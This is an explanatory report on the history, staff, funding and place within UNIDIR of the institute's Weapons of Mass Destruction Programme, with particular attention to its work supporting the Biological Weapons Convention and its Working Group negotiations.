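# The UNIDIR Weapons of Mass Destruction Programme: history, staff, funding and place within UNIDIR

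## What is UNIDIR, and where does its WMD Programme fit?

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) is a small research institute in Geneva that studies weapons and the international agreements that limit them. It is part of the United Nations but has its own statute, board and director. Its Weapons of Mass Destruction Programme (the WMD Programme) is one of five research programmes and works on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Much of its work is for the diplomats who negotiate about those weapons.

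### An autonomous institute inside the UN

At a special session of the UN General Assembly in 1978, the French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, proposed an international institute for disarmament research. The UN set up UNIDIR two years later, according to the United Nations (1991), within an existing body, the UN Institute for Training and Research. In a 1984 report, the United Nations called this "an interim arrangement". In 1982 the General Assembly decided that UNIDIR should be autonomous but work closely with the UN's disarmament department, the forerunner of today's UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). The General Assembly approved UNIDIR's statute on 17 December 1984, when it adopted *United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (1984) by 141 votes to one, with three abstentions.

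In practice, UNIDIR's autonomy is mostly about who may direct its work. Under the article on the director and staff in UNIDIR's published statute, the director drafts the work programme and the budget, hires and directs the staff, and may accept voluntary contributions from governments and others, which provide most of the institute's funding. Neither the director nor the staff may seek or take instructions from any government or other authority outside the UN. They are UN officials, with the legal protections of that status, and are subject to UN staff rules. The ban on outside instructions does not apply to the UN itself, whose Secretary-General appoints the director after consulting the board.

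The Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters, which has advised the Secretary-General on arms limitation since 1978, also serves as UNIDIR's Board of Trustees, according to UNODA. It oversees the institute's operations and finances, and reviews its yearly work plan and budget. UNIDIR lists fifteen members, including the chair, Shorna-Kay Richards, a Jamaican ambassador. The other members include Rose Gottemoeller, a former American arms negotiator; Anton Khlopkov, who directs a research centre in Moscow; and Zhihua Dong, a Chinese diplomat. This mix is useful because UNIDIR wants rival powers to listen to it.

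Robin Geiss has been director since April 2021. Each year the director sends the General Assembly a report (the Director's Report) on the past year's activities, with the current programme and financial plan and a proposal for the next. The latest is UNIDIR's *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2026), which covers 2025 and which the board endorsed in June 2026. It is the fullest single account of what the institute does, but its praise of the institute's work should be read with caution because the institute wrote it for an audience that includes its donors.

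### Research and advice, not negotiation

UNIDIR's current plan, *Strategic framework 2026–2030*, sets out five kinds of work: research, dialogue, advice, training and foresight. In practice, UNIDIR publishes studies, arranges meetings between officials from states that are on bad terms, briefs delegations before conferences and teaches diplomats who are new to disarmament. In 2025 it released 132 publications and organised 175 events.

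UNIDIR does not negotiate treaties, inspect sites or enforce rules. Governments negotiate the treaties, and UNODA, which is part of the UN Secretariat, supports their meetings by handling documents and registration and providing the secretary who sits beside the chair. UNIDIR's work is not binding, so a government can ignore a study it dislikes. Its researchers are also free to set out options that no delegation has asked for yet, which is harder for UNODA because it has to serve all the delegations at once.

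UNIDIR and UNODA are formally separate, but their daily work overlaps somewhat. They jointly run the Disarmament Orientation Course, which trained 47 Geneva-based diplomats in 2025, and organise events together alongside treaty meetings. UNIDIR (2026) records that the board, in its 2026 review, heard about plans to integrate UNIDIR's work more closely with UNODA's while preserving UNIDIR's research independence. The plans are part of UN80, the Secretary-General's reform drive.

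### Five programmes and two projects

UNIDIR divides its research among five standing programmes and two large projects. The table below condenses the one-line description of each in UNIDIR's *Roundup and Outlook 2026*.

| Unit | Type | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons of Mass Destruction | Programme | Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons |
| Security and Technology | Programme | Emerging technologies, including military AI and cybersecurity |
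| Conventional Weapons | Programme | Trafficking, diversion and safe management of arms and ammunition |
| Space Security | Programme | Norms and transparency in outer space |
| Integrated Approaches | Programme | Arms control that works for everyone, especially women and young people |
| Middle East WMD-Free Zone | Project | Dialogue and training on a regional ban |
| Managing Exits from Armed Conflict | Project | Data on how people leave armed groups and stay out |

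The names vary slightly between documents (the third programme is sometimes called "Conventional Arms"), but the structure has been steady. The same five programmes formed the core of the research agenda for 2022–2025. The institute's website still listed all seven units on 25 November 2026, when it carried a commentary by Khotcholava (2026), *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*.

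The Strategic Framework also sets out three "areas of excellence", which are themes rather than departments: arms control and disarmament, conflict prevention, and the governance of emerging technologies. Preventing the spread and use of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons comes under the first. But conflict prevention includes reducing miscalculation between states, which is a good part of nuclear specialists' work, and biotechnology could reasonably go under emerging technologies. Because the themes overlap in this way, the programmes are a better guide to who does what.

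Despite its name, the Middle East WMD-Free Zone project in the table is separate from the WMD Programme and has its own part of the Director's Report. The project serves one diplomatic process, the effort to rid the region of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, while the WMD Programme covers types of weapon and the worldwide treaties about them. In 2025 the project held four closed-door dialogues with officials and experts from all the countries of the region and representatives of nuclear-weapon states, and UNIDIR gave technical help to the secretariat of the UN conference on the zone.

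### What the WMD Programme works on

UNIDIR's page *Weapons of Mass Destruction* describes several kinds of work by the programme. It looks for ways to verify that parties keep their agreements, and it works on the governance of "dual-use" science, meaning materials and knowledge with both peaceful and military uses. It also promotes dialogue to make rival states more predictable to one another, and studies how someone might come to use a nuclear weapon.

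Nuclear matters get the most coverage in the report on 2025. Of its six paragraphs on the programme, three are nuclear, two cover chemical and biological weapons together, and the last is about disarmament talks in general. Paragraph counts are a crude measure and don't show how the programme divides its money or staff time, but they show that biology is one part of its work.

The first of the nuclear strand's two main parts deals with risk. In 2025 UNIDIR analysed how the nuclear-armed states perceive nuclear dangers, and examined the strategic, financial and humanitarian consequences a new arms race would have for China, Russia and the United States. For 2026 it planned tabletop exercises, in which participants play through a crisis on paper to test whether a proposed safety measure would help. It has also begun to support the secretariat of the independent Scientific Panel on the Effects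 of Nuclear War, whose investigation of the physical and social consequences of such a war runs until late 2027.

The other part is verification, for which UNIDIR has developed a concept it calls "demonstrative verification", meaning procedures that yield credible information about whether a state is keeping an agreement without long inspection clauses in the treaty. This is attractive when the large powers trust each other too little to agree on such clauses, but the method depends on states' willingness to demonstrate compliance and will be weakest where they are unwilling. In work tied to the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, UNIDIR drew up options for how states could report on their disarmament duties. It also hosted talks on safeguards for naval reactors, a sensitive subject because submarine fuel can end up outside routine inspection.

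The Director's Report points to the recent use of chemical weapons in Ukraine and to easier access to the technology, and rates the chemical and biological threat as the most dangerous since the end of the Cold War. UNIDIR's response for 2026 was an initiative to strengthen the Chemical Weapons Convention's industry verification system, under which inspectors visit chemical plants.

The biological work described in the same report includes studies of emerging threats and new technologies, including AI, a training course, and support for states trying to strengthen the treaty on biological weapons. It also includes a plan to "develop a biological disarmament verification mechanism". This must mean designing one, because governments would have to adopt it, and they have been failing to agree on one for a quarter of a century.

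### The Biological Weapons Convention

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, bans members from developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring or retaining biological weapons. Members may keep dangerous microbes and toxins, but only of kinds and in quantities they can justify for peaceful purposes such as making vaccines. They must destroy any biological weapons they have or divert them to peaceful use, and must not transfer them to others. The convention also provides for consultation when one state suspects another (Article V), help for a state that has come under attack (Article VII) and cooperation in peaceful biology (Article X). It had 187 members by 2024 (BWC Implementation Support Unit, 2024).

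The BWC's prohibition is sweeping, but the convention has few institutions to support it. In a message to BWC members in December 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres pointed out that it has no permanent body to assess developments in science, no dedicated mechanism for cooperation and no means of verifying that members comply, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). The Chemical Weapons Convention, by comparison, has an organisation with inspectors. BWC members spent years negotiating a legally binding protocol to fill the gap, but the talks stopped in 2001.

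The convention does have an Implementation Support Unit. The treaty text provides for no institution, so the members created the unit at their review conference in December 2006, and they pay for it, as UN Geneva (2007) reported when it opened. The unit is part of UNODA's Geneva branch, and a UNODA job notice describes it as the core of the secretariat for BWC meetings. It also receives and distributes the information that members submit each year as a confidence-building measure, and it matches requests for help with offers. It does some work in the field as well. UNODA's *Voluntary contributions support BWC implementation* describes the unit's long-term support for African states that want to put the convention into domestic law.

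When BWC members meet, the Implementation Support Unit runs the meeting, and UNIDIR contributes a study, a briefing or a lunchtime panel. The BWC has no inspectors or scientists of its own, which leaves UNIDIR more room to contribute than it might otherwise have.

### The Working Group and its deadline

The members hold a review conference roughly every five years to take stock of the convention and decide what to do next. The ninth, in 2022, set up the Working Group on the Strengthening of the Biological Weapons Convention (the Working Group). Its mandate, read out again in the United Nations' *The eighth session of the Working Group* (2026), is to develop "specific and effective measures, including possible legally-binding measures". The mention of possible legally binding measures was a real concession after two decades without negotiations on verification.

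The daily bulletins of Richard Guthrie, who has reported on BWC meetings since 2006, are the best public record of how the group has fared. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) lists its seven topics:

- international cooperation and assistance
- developments in science and technology
- confidence-building and transparency
- compliance and verification
- national implementation
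- help for a state under attack
- organisation and finance

The review conference also proposed two new mechanisms, one to review science and technology and the other to organise cooperation, and asked the group to recommend how they should work. Negotiators treat the two as a pair and have even reordered paragraphs to give both texts the same structure.

The group decides by consensus, so a single delegation can hold up its work. CBW Events noted that the review conference had encouraged the group to finish, if possible, before the end of 2025, the convention's fiftieth anniversary year. The December 2025 session closed without a final report, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), and the chair, Brazilian ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, called delegates back for February 2026 and again for August.

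The Implementation Support Unit calculated that, by the end of the August session, delegations had agreed 93.5 per cent of the draft report, formally or informally. That figure overstates their progress, because agreement on any paragraph is provisional until delegations agree on the whole report. On the first day of that session, several delegations declined to confirm in plenary what they had accepted in informal talks. The remaining text also covers the oldest disputes. Importing countries want to be able to challenge the denial of export licences, while exporting countries want sole control over those decisions. The United States objected to a trust fund that could take money from the European Union and other donors that are not member states. Delegations had not settled how far the new bodies should operate by consensus, or what powers the annual meeting of members should have over them.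 Iran and Russia had raised objections in earlier sessions, and in August the United States was more than once the only delegation withholding agreement.

Even if the Working Group succeeds, its draft would not give the BWC a verification system, only another open-ended working group to discuss the subject. In August, delegations were still arguing over whether anything that came of those discussions could be legally binding. A scientific review mechanism is much closer than a verification system.

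The tenth session, the last before the mandate runs out, opened on 7 December 2026 with the report unfinished. Delegates had five days to finish it, according to the timetable in UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*. Guterres asked them by video to reach consensus that week, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. Any recommendations then go to the tenth review conference, in 2027, for adoption. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, had warned in August that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding". Meyer warned delegates that if the 2027 conference merely starts another process instead of putting the decisions into effect itself, the members may have to wait for the following conference, in 2032.

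## How did the programme come to work on the Biological Weapons Convention?

UNIDIR worked on biological weapons before it had a WMD Programme, and they were a small part of the programme's work for most of its first ten years. Its work on them grew from about 2019, some three years before BWC members set up the Working Group. The dates come mostly from the Director's Reports.

### From three themes to a named programme

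In 2005 UNIDIR had no unit for any particular type of weapon. In its report to the UN General Assembly that July, it grouped its work under global, regional and human security. Biological and chemical weapons took up three paragraphs of the global security section, which also covered missiles and outer space.

In its early work on the BWC, UNIDIR mostly hosted meetings and published articles by outside academics. It had helped to found the Geneva Forum, a discussion series it ran with the Quakers' UN office and a research centre at Geneva's Graduate Institute. In 2004 and 2005 the Forum held several sessions on where the BWC was heading after thirty years. UNIDIR also co-sponsored a seminar with France, Switzerland and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy to mark eighty years of the Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. It published an issue of its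 journal, *Disarmament Forum*, on the science, with articles on the misuse of neuroscience, attacks on the immune system and codes of conduct for researchers. It was also planning a course with two other institutes to alert bioscientists to how others could misuse their work.

By 2009 the biological part of the report to the UN General Assembly had shrunk to one paragraph. It covered preparations for the 2011 review conference and a side event on the BWC's confidence-building measures, held alongside the members' meeting in December 2008. Theresa Hitchens, who had arrived as UNIDIR's director in January 2009, was already planning to reorganise the institute's work.

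She did so within a year. Hitchens's 2010 report to the UN General Assembly (reposted on a peace-news website in Landl, 2010, *United Nations Disarmament Report*) divided the work into five categories, with "weapons of mass destruction" first. Another category, "weapons of societal disruption", covered conventional arms. She wrote that the new structure would help UNIDIR to cover its mandate, give readers easier ways into the research and "help donors to focus on areas of interest". Donors mattered because voluntary contributions made up about 90 per cent of the budget, and the financial crisis had made them harder to raise.

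The programme first appears by name in 2010, though Hitchens called it a category. In her July 2012 report to the UN General Assembly, she called the five categories research programmes. UNIDIR later cut the number to four and then went back to five, but it kept weapons of mass destruction throughout. Around 2020 it lengthened the programme's name to "weapons of mass destruction and other strategic weapons". The programme then included space security, which became a separate programme in 2021. By its report on 2023, UNIDIR had returned to the shorter name.

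In 2010 the new category's three projects were all nuclear. They dealt with the fuel cycle, the test ban treaty and a possible ban on producing fissile material, the explosive core of a nuclear weapon. UNIDIR mentioned biological weapons only in its plans, where it promised to keep helping diplomats prepare for the 2011 review conference. The nuclear emphasis was in keeping with UNIDIR's statute, under which it studies disarmament "in all fields, particularly in the nuclear field".

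### Revill's peer-review proposal

UNIDIR kept that promise in the autumn of 2011, when it published a volume of essays with UNODA on the BWC meetings of 2007 to 2010 and held a seminar on the procedures and goals of the coming conference. Both were aids for people already involved in the process. In early 2013 UNIDIR published a more ambitious study, *A Peer-Review Mechanism for the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention*, by James Revill, who later joined the programme. UNIDIR told the UN General Assembly that the study explored how peer review could help members implement the treaty better and promote confidence in their compliance.

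Peer review is already used elsewhere. OECD members, for example, use it to examine one another's economic policies. In a peer review, a government describes how it meets its obligations. Experts from other governments read the account, question officials and often visit, then write a report with recommendations. Under the BWC, reviewers might look at the law that makes it a crime to develop a biological weapon, the licensing of laboratories that hold dangerous microbes, export controls, and how the government compiles its yearly declaration. France had proposed such a scheme to BWC members in 2011, and it underwent a trial review in Paris in December 2013.

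The reviews are attractive because states don't have to agree on a new treaty or pay for an inspectorate. A few willing states can begin while the debate about verification continues. Reviewers may well find that a country has no law against making a biological weapon, or that the ministry that supervises laboratories has no contact with the one that files the declaration. A government may be unaware of such problems and glad to learn of them.

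But peer review cannot show that a state has no weapons programme. The host government chooses which buildings reviewers see and which officials they meet, and a state with something to hide would show them other buildings or decline to volunteer. Even an honest visit may not settle the question of intent, because much of the equipment used to make vaccines can also be used to grow agents for weapons. A good review is useful evidence that a government takes its obligations seriously, but that is much weaker than evidence of compliance. Some governments that wanted a binding protocol worried that voluntary reviews would become a substitute for it.

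UNIDIR's next documented BWC project was a 2016 tabletop exercise on Article VII, the promise of help to a state under attack. UNIDIR reported to the UN General Assembly that it ran the exercise with the Foundation for Strategic Research, a Paris think tank. Government experts from several regions worked through a scenario in which someone deliberately spreads a disease, and discussed how other members would organise a response. UNIDIR presented the results at a side event of the review conference that November. The exercise was useful because no state had ever invoked Article VII, so members had no earlier response to learn from.

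The other four projects that the programme completed that year all concerned nuclear weapons. UNIDIR explained that it had expanded its nuclear work because governments had taken a renewed interest in nuclear questions. Four years later, it made the same kind of argument about biology.

### Growth before the Working Group

In mid-2019 the programme began work on how to get states to comply with the treaties on weapons of mass destruction, and what to do when they don't. By the end of 2020 it had produced nine reports on the nuclear, chemical and biological treaties and on arms control between Russia and the United States. UNIDIR told the UN General Assembly that it had "scaled up" its BWC work during 2020, amid the COVID-19 pandemic and ahead of the next review conference. It briefed BWC members on scientific advances and on ways to strengthen the convention's institutions.

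UNIDIR's interest in biology extended beyond the WMD Programme. In 2020 the Security and Technology Programme devoted its work on new inventions to the life sciences. It published a report on the most relevant advances, which were also the theme of its annual conference, the Innovations Dialogue. More than 600 people attended online. UNIDIR also held a webinar on gender, biological weapons and COVID-19.

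In June 2021 UNIDIR published a study of how BWC members might keep up with science and technology. The convention's ban is general enough to cover weapons that nobody had thought of in 1975, but members still have to recognise dangerous developments. The main difficulty in designing a standing body to help them is deciding who should sit on it. If every member can send experts, small states have a voice and the conclusions carry wide support, but a meeting of that size is a poor place to settle technical questions, and many of those present will be diplomats. A small panel of specialists, like the Chemical Weapons Convention's 25-member scientific advisory board, can work faster and in more depth, but governments are likely to quarrel over who picks the members and which regions get the seats.

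UNIDIR proposed combining a large, open body with a small one. It called this the "UNIDIR hybrid" when reporting to the UN General Assembly, and listed it as an example of how its research had shaped members' views. The combination is sensible, but it mostly shifts the dispute to the large body. If the small body's findings must pass through the large one, and the large one works by consensus, a single government can still block a finding it dislikes. Five years later, delegations in the Working Group were arguing about how far consensus should apply.

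In the same July 2022 report, UNIDIR announced that it was narrowing the compliance work to chemical and biological weapons. Biology had previously been one of several subjects in a general study of treaties. The announcement came before BWC members created the Working Group.

### What UNIDIR supplied after 2022

The Working Group met often, on a wide range of subjects. Many missions in Geneva are small, and one diplomat may follow several treaties at once, so the meetings quickly created a steady demand for briefings.

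UNIDIR's output from 2023 closely follows the Working Group's agenda. That year, according to its report to the UN General Assembly, it produced publications and briefings on verification, transparency and the effects of biology merging with other technologies. It also held an event on biological risks and biosecurity with UNODA and the World Health Organization. For 2024, it planned webinars for the Working Group and research on voluntary transparency measures. In 2025, it briefed states and organised further events with UNODA.

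The programme's most durable product for the convention is probably the National Implementation Measures Database, which covers the laws and regulations by which each country applies the convention at home. National implementation is one of the Working Group's topics. UNIDIR began building the database in 2023, and by the end of 2024 it had in-depth profiles of all 187 members. An official drafting a law on dangerous microbes can use it to look up what a neighbouring country did. The database has the same limit as a peer review, but to a greater degree, because it records what a state has enacted and not whether anyone enforces it.

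UNIDIR held events on four continents and ran an online campaign to promote the database. It reported to the UN General Assembly that people in more than 190 countries had used the database, which is more countries than the convention has members. This is good evidence that the database became widely known, but it doesn't show how many officials used it more than once or whether any of them changed a law.

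UNIDIR also runs a five-month Biological Weapons Convention Advanced Education Course, partly online. In 2025 it took 25 diplomats and scientists, most of them from the global South. They spent a week in Geneva, where they took part in a simulation exercise and met the Working Group. In the same report to the UN General Assembly, UNIDIR also listed an advanced course on biosecurity governance for 20 "emerging leaders", which may be a second course or another description of the first. The numbers are small next to the convention's membership, but even a few better-prepared delegates could make a difference, because under the consensus rule a delegate who doesn't follow a technical proposal has reason to withhold agreement.

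Verification is the hardest of the subjects UNIDIR has taken on. Nuclear inspectors can measure quantities of uranium and plutonium and check whether any is missing, but a state could destroy its stock of microbes before a visit and grow a new one afterwards from a sample that fits in a pocket. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep foreign inspectors out of their laboratories. After publishing on verification in 2023, UNIDIR contributed to expert seminars in 2024 on verification and on a scientific advisory body. It wanted the verification mechanism it planned for 2026 to deal with "threats both present and future". A mechanism limited to known microbes and equipment would be easier to design but would soon be out of date. A broader one would require inspectors to judge the purpose of research that has many possible uses.

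The plan for 2026 also included help with preventing bioterrorism, which is mainly about whether governments control laboratories and materials on their own territory, and much less about whether they are breaking the convention themselves. Khotcholava's commentary on how to strengthen the convention, published on UNIDIR's website in November 2026, returned to the wider range of threats.

### Why the work grew

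The Working Group cannot have been the original cause of the programme's work on the Convention, because the compliance reports, the 2020 expansion, the hybrid and the decision to concentrate on chemical and biological weapons all came before it. But its influence on the later work is well documented. UNIDIR named the group as the body it meant to support in 2024, and much of what UNIDIR produced matches the group's agenda item by item.

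UNIDIR pointed to the pandemic and the approaching review conference as reasons for the earlier growth. Both are plausible, since governments had seen during COVID-19 what an outbreak could do to them, and review conferences had prompted biological work at UNIDIR in 2011 and 2016. The convention's gaps were decades old, so they explain why there was work to do but not why UNIDIR did much more of it around 2020.

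It is reasonable to infer that staff expertise played a part, because Revill had written on BWC compliance for UNIDIR in 2013 and the research agenda of an institute with a few dozen people depends heavily on who works there. UNIDIR has said repeatedly that voluntary contributions pay for all its research programmes, and by 2023 only 6 per cent of its income was unrestricted, so some donors must have been willing to pay for work on biological weapons. It is much harder to establish whether donors asked for this work or agreed to fund it after UNIDIR proposed it.

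The growth of the whole institute probably also explains a good deal. UNIDIR went from 19 staff and $3 million in revenue in 2018 to 58 staff and $12.9 million in 2023. Biology made up one of the programme's five completed projects in 2016 and half of one of its three work streams in 2023, which on this very rough count is no larger a share. Biology may just have kept its place as the programme became much bigger.

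### Have states used it?

UNIDIR often praises its own work in its reports. In its report on 2024, it wrote that the expert seminars to which it contributed "drove progress" on verification and scientific advice, and in its report on 2025, that it had received "plaudits" from the Working Group and its members. It also quoted the group's chair as saying that UNIDIR's work in 2023 "inspired" the members. The chair is outside the institute, but UNIDIR selected the single word it quoted, and a chair who depends on outside help is likely to be generous with thanks.

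UNIDIR reported that several BWC members had acknowledged its contribution at the 2021 meetings of experts and of member states. These statements are better evidence because governments made them in front of one another and anyone can check them against the record. They show that delegations had noticed the work and found it helpful, but not that any government changed its position.

Download figures are weak evidence for the same conclusion. The nine compliance reports issued by the end of 2020 had drawn a little over 1,800 downloads, or about 200 each. The five issued in 2021 drew more than 2,800, or about 560 each. Both sets covered other weapons as well as biological ones, and downloads don't measure how many people read the reports.

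The UNIDIR proposal most likely to have had real influence is the hybrid, a compromise between governments that wanted a scientific body with a seat for everyone and those that wanted a small panel of experts. The review conference proposed its science mechanism in 2022, a year after UNIDIR's study, so the study may have helped. But several governments had been asking for a scientific body well before 2021, and the conference might have proposed one anyway. UNIDIR is more likely to have influenced the mechanism's design. If the 2027 review conference creates the mechanism, its membership rules can be compared with what UNIDIR proposed.

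## Who runs the programme, and who pays for it?

A specialist in biological weapons runs the WMD Programme, although most of its senior staff work on nuclear weapons. Governments and other donors pay for almost all of its work. UNIDIR publishes how much each donor gives to the institute, but far less about who pays for this programme.

### James Revill

James Revill heads both the WMD Programme and the Space Security Programme. He wrote his doctorate at the University of Bradford on the evolution of the BWC. According to UNIDIR's *James Revill*, he held fellowships at Bradford's disarmament research centre and at the Landau Network Volta Centre in Italy, then joined the Harvard Sussex Program, a University of Sussex research group on chemical and biological weapons. He had worked as a consultant to UNIDIR before he went to Sussex, according to the university's staff profile, *Dr James Revill*,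 so his work for UNIDIR began before his 2013 study of peer review.

His early research was mostly about scientists. In 2006 he and Malcolm Dando, a Bradford colleague, proposed a Hippocratic-style oath to alert biologists to the misuse of their work, and he went on to study how universities in Europe and Japan taught the subject. At Sussex he turned to the convention itself. The university's list of his publications, *James Revill*, includes an estimate of what various compliance schemes would cost (2015), a study for the EU of the consultation article (2016) and a paper on "an incremental approach to compliance" (2017). UNIDIR's biological work after 2019 covers largely the same topics, which makes it more likely that his expertise helped to shape it.

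Revill probably took over from John Borrie. Borrie had been at UNIDIR since 2004, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, a network of European research institutes. SIPRI's undated profile, *John Borrie*, describes him as leading the programme under the longer name it took around 2020. In April 2021, UNIDIR published a guide to the ninth BWC review conference that the two men wrote with two others. Revill had his present title by July 2024, when *2023 Biorisks, Biosecurity and Biological Disarmament Conference Report* (Feakes, Garzon Maceda and colleagues, 2024) listed him as head of both programmes. None of these sources dates the handover, so it could have happened between about 2020 and mid-2024.

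Revill heads both the WMD Programme and the Space Security Programme because space security was part of the WMD Programme until 2021. The arrangement also saves a salary, since none of the Space Security Programme's 4.5 posts in 2025 was for a head, but it leaves the WMD Programme with only part of Revill's time. Revill still held both jobs in August 2026, according to UNIDIR's *Our people*.

### Staff and fellows

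In January 2026 UNIDIR listed 21 people under the programme. Eight were fellows or senior fellows, most of them well-known outside experts, and five, including Revill, also worked on space security. UNIDIR gives their titles but not their subjects, so the table groups them by subject based on their publications and earlier careers. It omits Clarisse Bertherat, a researcher, and Nick Arndt, a graduate trainee, because their subjects are less clear.

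| Subject | Staff and consultants | Fellows and senior fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Pavel Podvig, Andrey Baklitskiy, Luiza Delaflora Cassol, Sarah Ruth Opatowski, Andreas Persbo | Tim Caughley, Beatrice Fihn, Gaukhar Mukhatzhanova, William Potter, Tatsujiro Suzuki, Elayne Whyte Gómez |
| Chemical and biological | James Revill, Sonia Drobysz | Alexander Ghionis, Ahmet Üzümcü |
| Space (shared) | Almudena Azcárate Ortega, Laetitia Cesari, Sarah Erickson, Chelsea Mai | None |

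The fellows bring experience that UNIDIR could not afford full time. Üzümcü used to run the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Whyte Gómez, a Costa Rican diplomat, presided over the negotiation of the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, and Fihn led the campaign that won the Nobel Peace Prize for promoting it.

The programme's biological side looks thinly staffed. Podvig and Baklitskiy, the two resident senior researchers, are both nuclear specialists, and Drobysz is a non-resident consultant. Revill wrote the programme's 2023 primer on BWC verification and its 2024 briefing on possible models. UNIDIR turned to four outside experts, from India, Canada, Russia and the United States, for a companion report. Opatowski wrote a 2025 report on teaching biosecurity to life scientists, and then a compendium of proposals for reducing nuclear risk. Drawing on people in this way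 is sensible for a small team, but the biological work depends heavily on Revill, who also manages nuclear, chemical and space research.

### Why most researchers are contractors

The WMD Programme had 10 of UNIDIR's 77 full-time-equivalent posts in 2025, up from nine the year before. The Security and Technology Programme had 20.5, and Conventional Weapons had 15.5. UNIDIR's total includes a few vacant posts, such as deputy director.

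Only two of the programme's ten posts have ordinary UN staff contracts. One is Revill's, and the other is an administrative post made up of two half-posts. UNIDIR fills the other eight, including all the research posts, through the UN Office for Project Services (UNOPS), which hires people and manages projects for others. The Secretary-General recommended this model for the institute, which reserves staff contracts for heads and deputy heads of programme and for central posts.

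The arrangement lets UNIDIR, which depends on grants, expand a team when a donor pays for a project and shrink it when the money ends, without building up the long-term benefits owed to UN staff after they leave. UNOPS charged about $379,000 for handling 55 contracts in 2025, or about $6,900 each on top of pay. Even with this fee, UNIDIR finds the arrangement cheaper than staff contracts. The researchers get leave similar to that of UN staff, help with moving costs and Swiss residence permits for their families.

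The researchers' pay is fixed in US dollars with no adjustment for exchange rates, so those in Geneva, who pay their rent in Swiss francs, lose real income when the dollar falls against the franc. UNIDIR gave small rises each year from 2023 to 2025 but had budgeted none for 2026, and it admits that keeping good people is a challenge. Each departure matters in such a small team. María Garzón Maceda, the project coordinator who worked with Revill on the BWC and on the 2023 biosecurity conference, was no longer on the programme's list by January 2026. No published source gives the reason, which may have had nothing to do with pay.

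### The money in 2025

In 2025 UNIDIR took in $12.7 million, down from $14.3 million in 2024, and spent $13.6 million. It covered the shortfall with money left over from earlier years and ended the year with $10.6 million remaining.

The UN contributes little. Its subvention, a yearly grant from the regular budget, came to about $786,000, of which $719,000 paid the salaries of the director and the executive officer. Most of the rest paid for briefings to the UN's regional groups and three events outside the rich countries. The UN's budget does not fund any head of programme. In December 2024, at the General Assembly's request, UNODA worked out what it would take to fund an "irreducible core" of the institute. It identified five further posts, including the head of the WMD Programme (UNIDIR, 2025).

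The UN's financial crisis interrupted this before it produced any result. UNIDIR has since been arguing for exemption from a 20 per cent cut that would reduce the subvention to $629,000, which would not cover the two salaries it pays for now.

UNIDIR counted 44 donors in 2025. Four were UN sources, including the regular budget, and another 18 gave less than $20,000 each. Cameroon gave $620. These small gifts totalled about $171,000, so their value is mainly political. They allow UNIDIR to say that every region supports it.

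Most of the money comes from a few donors. The table lists the five largest in 2025, followed by the five permanent members of the Security Council. Amounts are in thousands of dollars, before refunds.

| Donor | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 1,380 | 2,026 |
| Germany | 3,423 | 1,967 |
| Switzerland | 791 | 953 |
| Norway | 935 | 930 |
| Italy | 100 | 920 |
| United Kingdom | 873 | 388 |
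| France | 311 | 201 |
| United States | 1,796 | 150 |
| Russia | 100 | 100 |
| China | 20 | 20 |

The top five donors gave about three-fifths of all voluntary contributions. UNIDIR is proud that all five permanent members of the Security Council have now given for four years running. This helps a disarmament institute, because it is harder for a government to dismiss research from a body it supports. But the permanent members together provided less than 8 per cent of voluntary contributions in 2025, down from almost a quarter in 2024. Microsoft gave $250,000, more than either the United States or France.

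The United States accounted for nearly three-quarters of the fall in contributions from the five permanent members. A US funding freeze in early 2025 immediately affected six staff positions at UNIDIR, and over the year the institute refunded the United States about $300,000, twice what it received from the country. The accounts give no reason for the refund. Refunds are not unusual. In 2024, UNIDIR returned $377,000 to the EU and also returned more to Australia than Australia gave. The United States contributed another $100,000 in early 2026, so it has not stopped giving altogether.

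### Earmarking

Earmarking is a donor's restriction on how UNIDIR may use a gift. A tightly earmarked gift pays for one project, such as a study or course. A softly earmarked gift goes to a whole programme, whose head can decide how to spend it. UNIDIR can spend an unearmarked gift on anything within its mandate.

In 2025, 44 per cent of donor money was tightly earmarked, 49 per cent was softly earmarked and 7 per cent was unearmarked. This was better for UNIDIR than 2024, when 59 per cent was tightly earmarked and 5 per cent unearmarked, because programme heads have noticeably more freedom in how they use softly earmarked money. The General Assembly has appealed to member states for contributions with fewer conditions. Unearmarked money still came to only $910,000 for the entire institute in 2025, and UNIDIR uses part of such money to maintain a reserve.

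Restricted gifts help pay for shared costs. UNIDIR takes a standard charge of 13 per cent on most of these gifts, or 7 per cent on money from the EU and UN agencies, and spends it on budgeting, fundraising, communications and the services it buys from the UN's Geneva office.

### Who pays for the WMD Programme?

The donor tables in the Director's Reports cover the whole institute, with no budget for the WMD Programme and no breakdown of donors by programme. The report on 2023 included an explanatory note to the accounts as an annex, according to the UN General Assembly's catalogue, but the reports on 2024 and 2025 only link to one. The programme cost roughly $2 million in 2025 if its share of UNIDIR's spending was close to its share of posts, but this estimate could easily be wrong by several hundred thousand dollars.

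The acknowledgements in the programme's own publications are more specific, though patchy. Effective Giving, a philanthropic organisation that advises wealthy donors and makes grants, appears repeatedly in those for the biological work. Feakes and colleagues noted in July 2024 that it supported the whole chemical and biological workstream, and it funded both reports on BWC verification that UNIDIR issued that November and December. China and Effective Giving jointly funded the 2023 primer on the same subject. For the nuclear work, Japan funded a 2024 paper on a treaty to end the production of fissile material. The Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland paid for a 2023 experiment at a Swiss military site that tested how inspectors could confirm that a storage building held no nuclear weapons.

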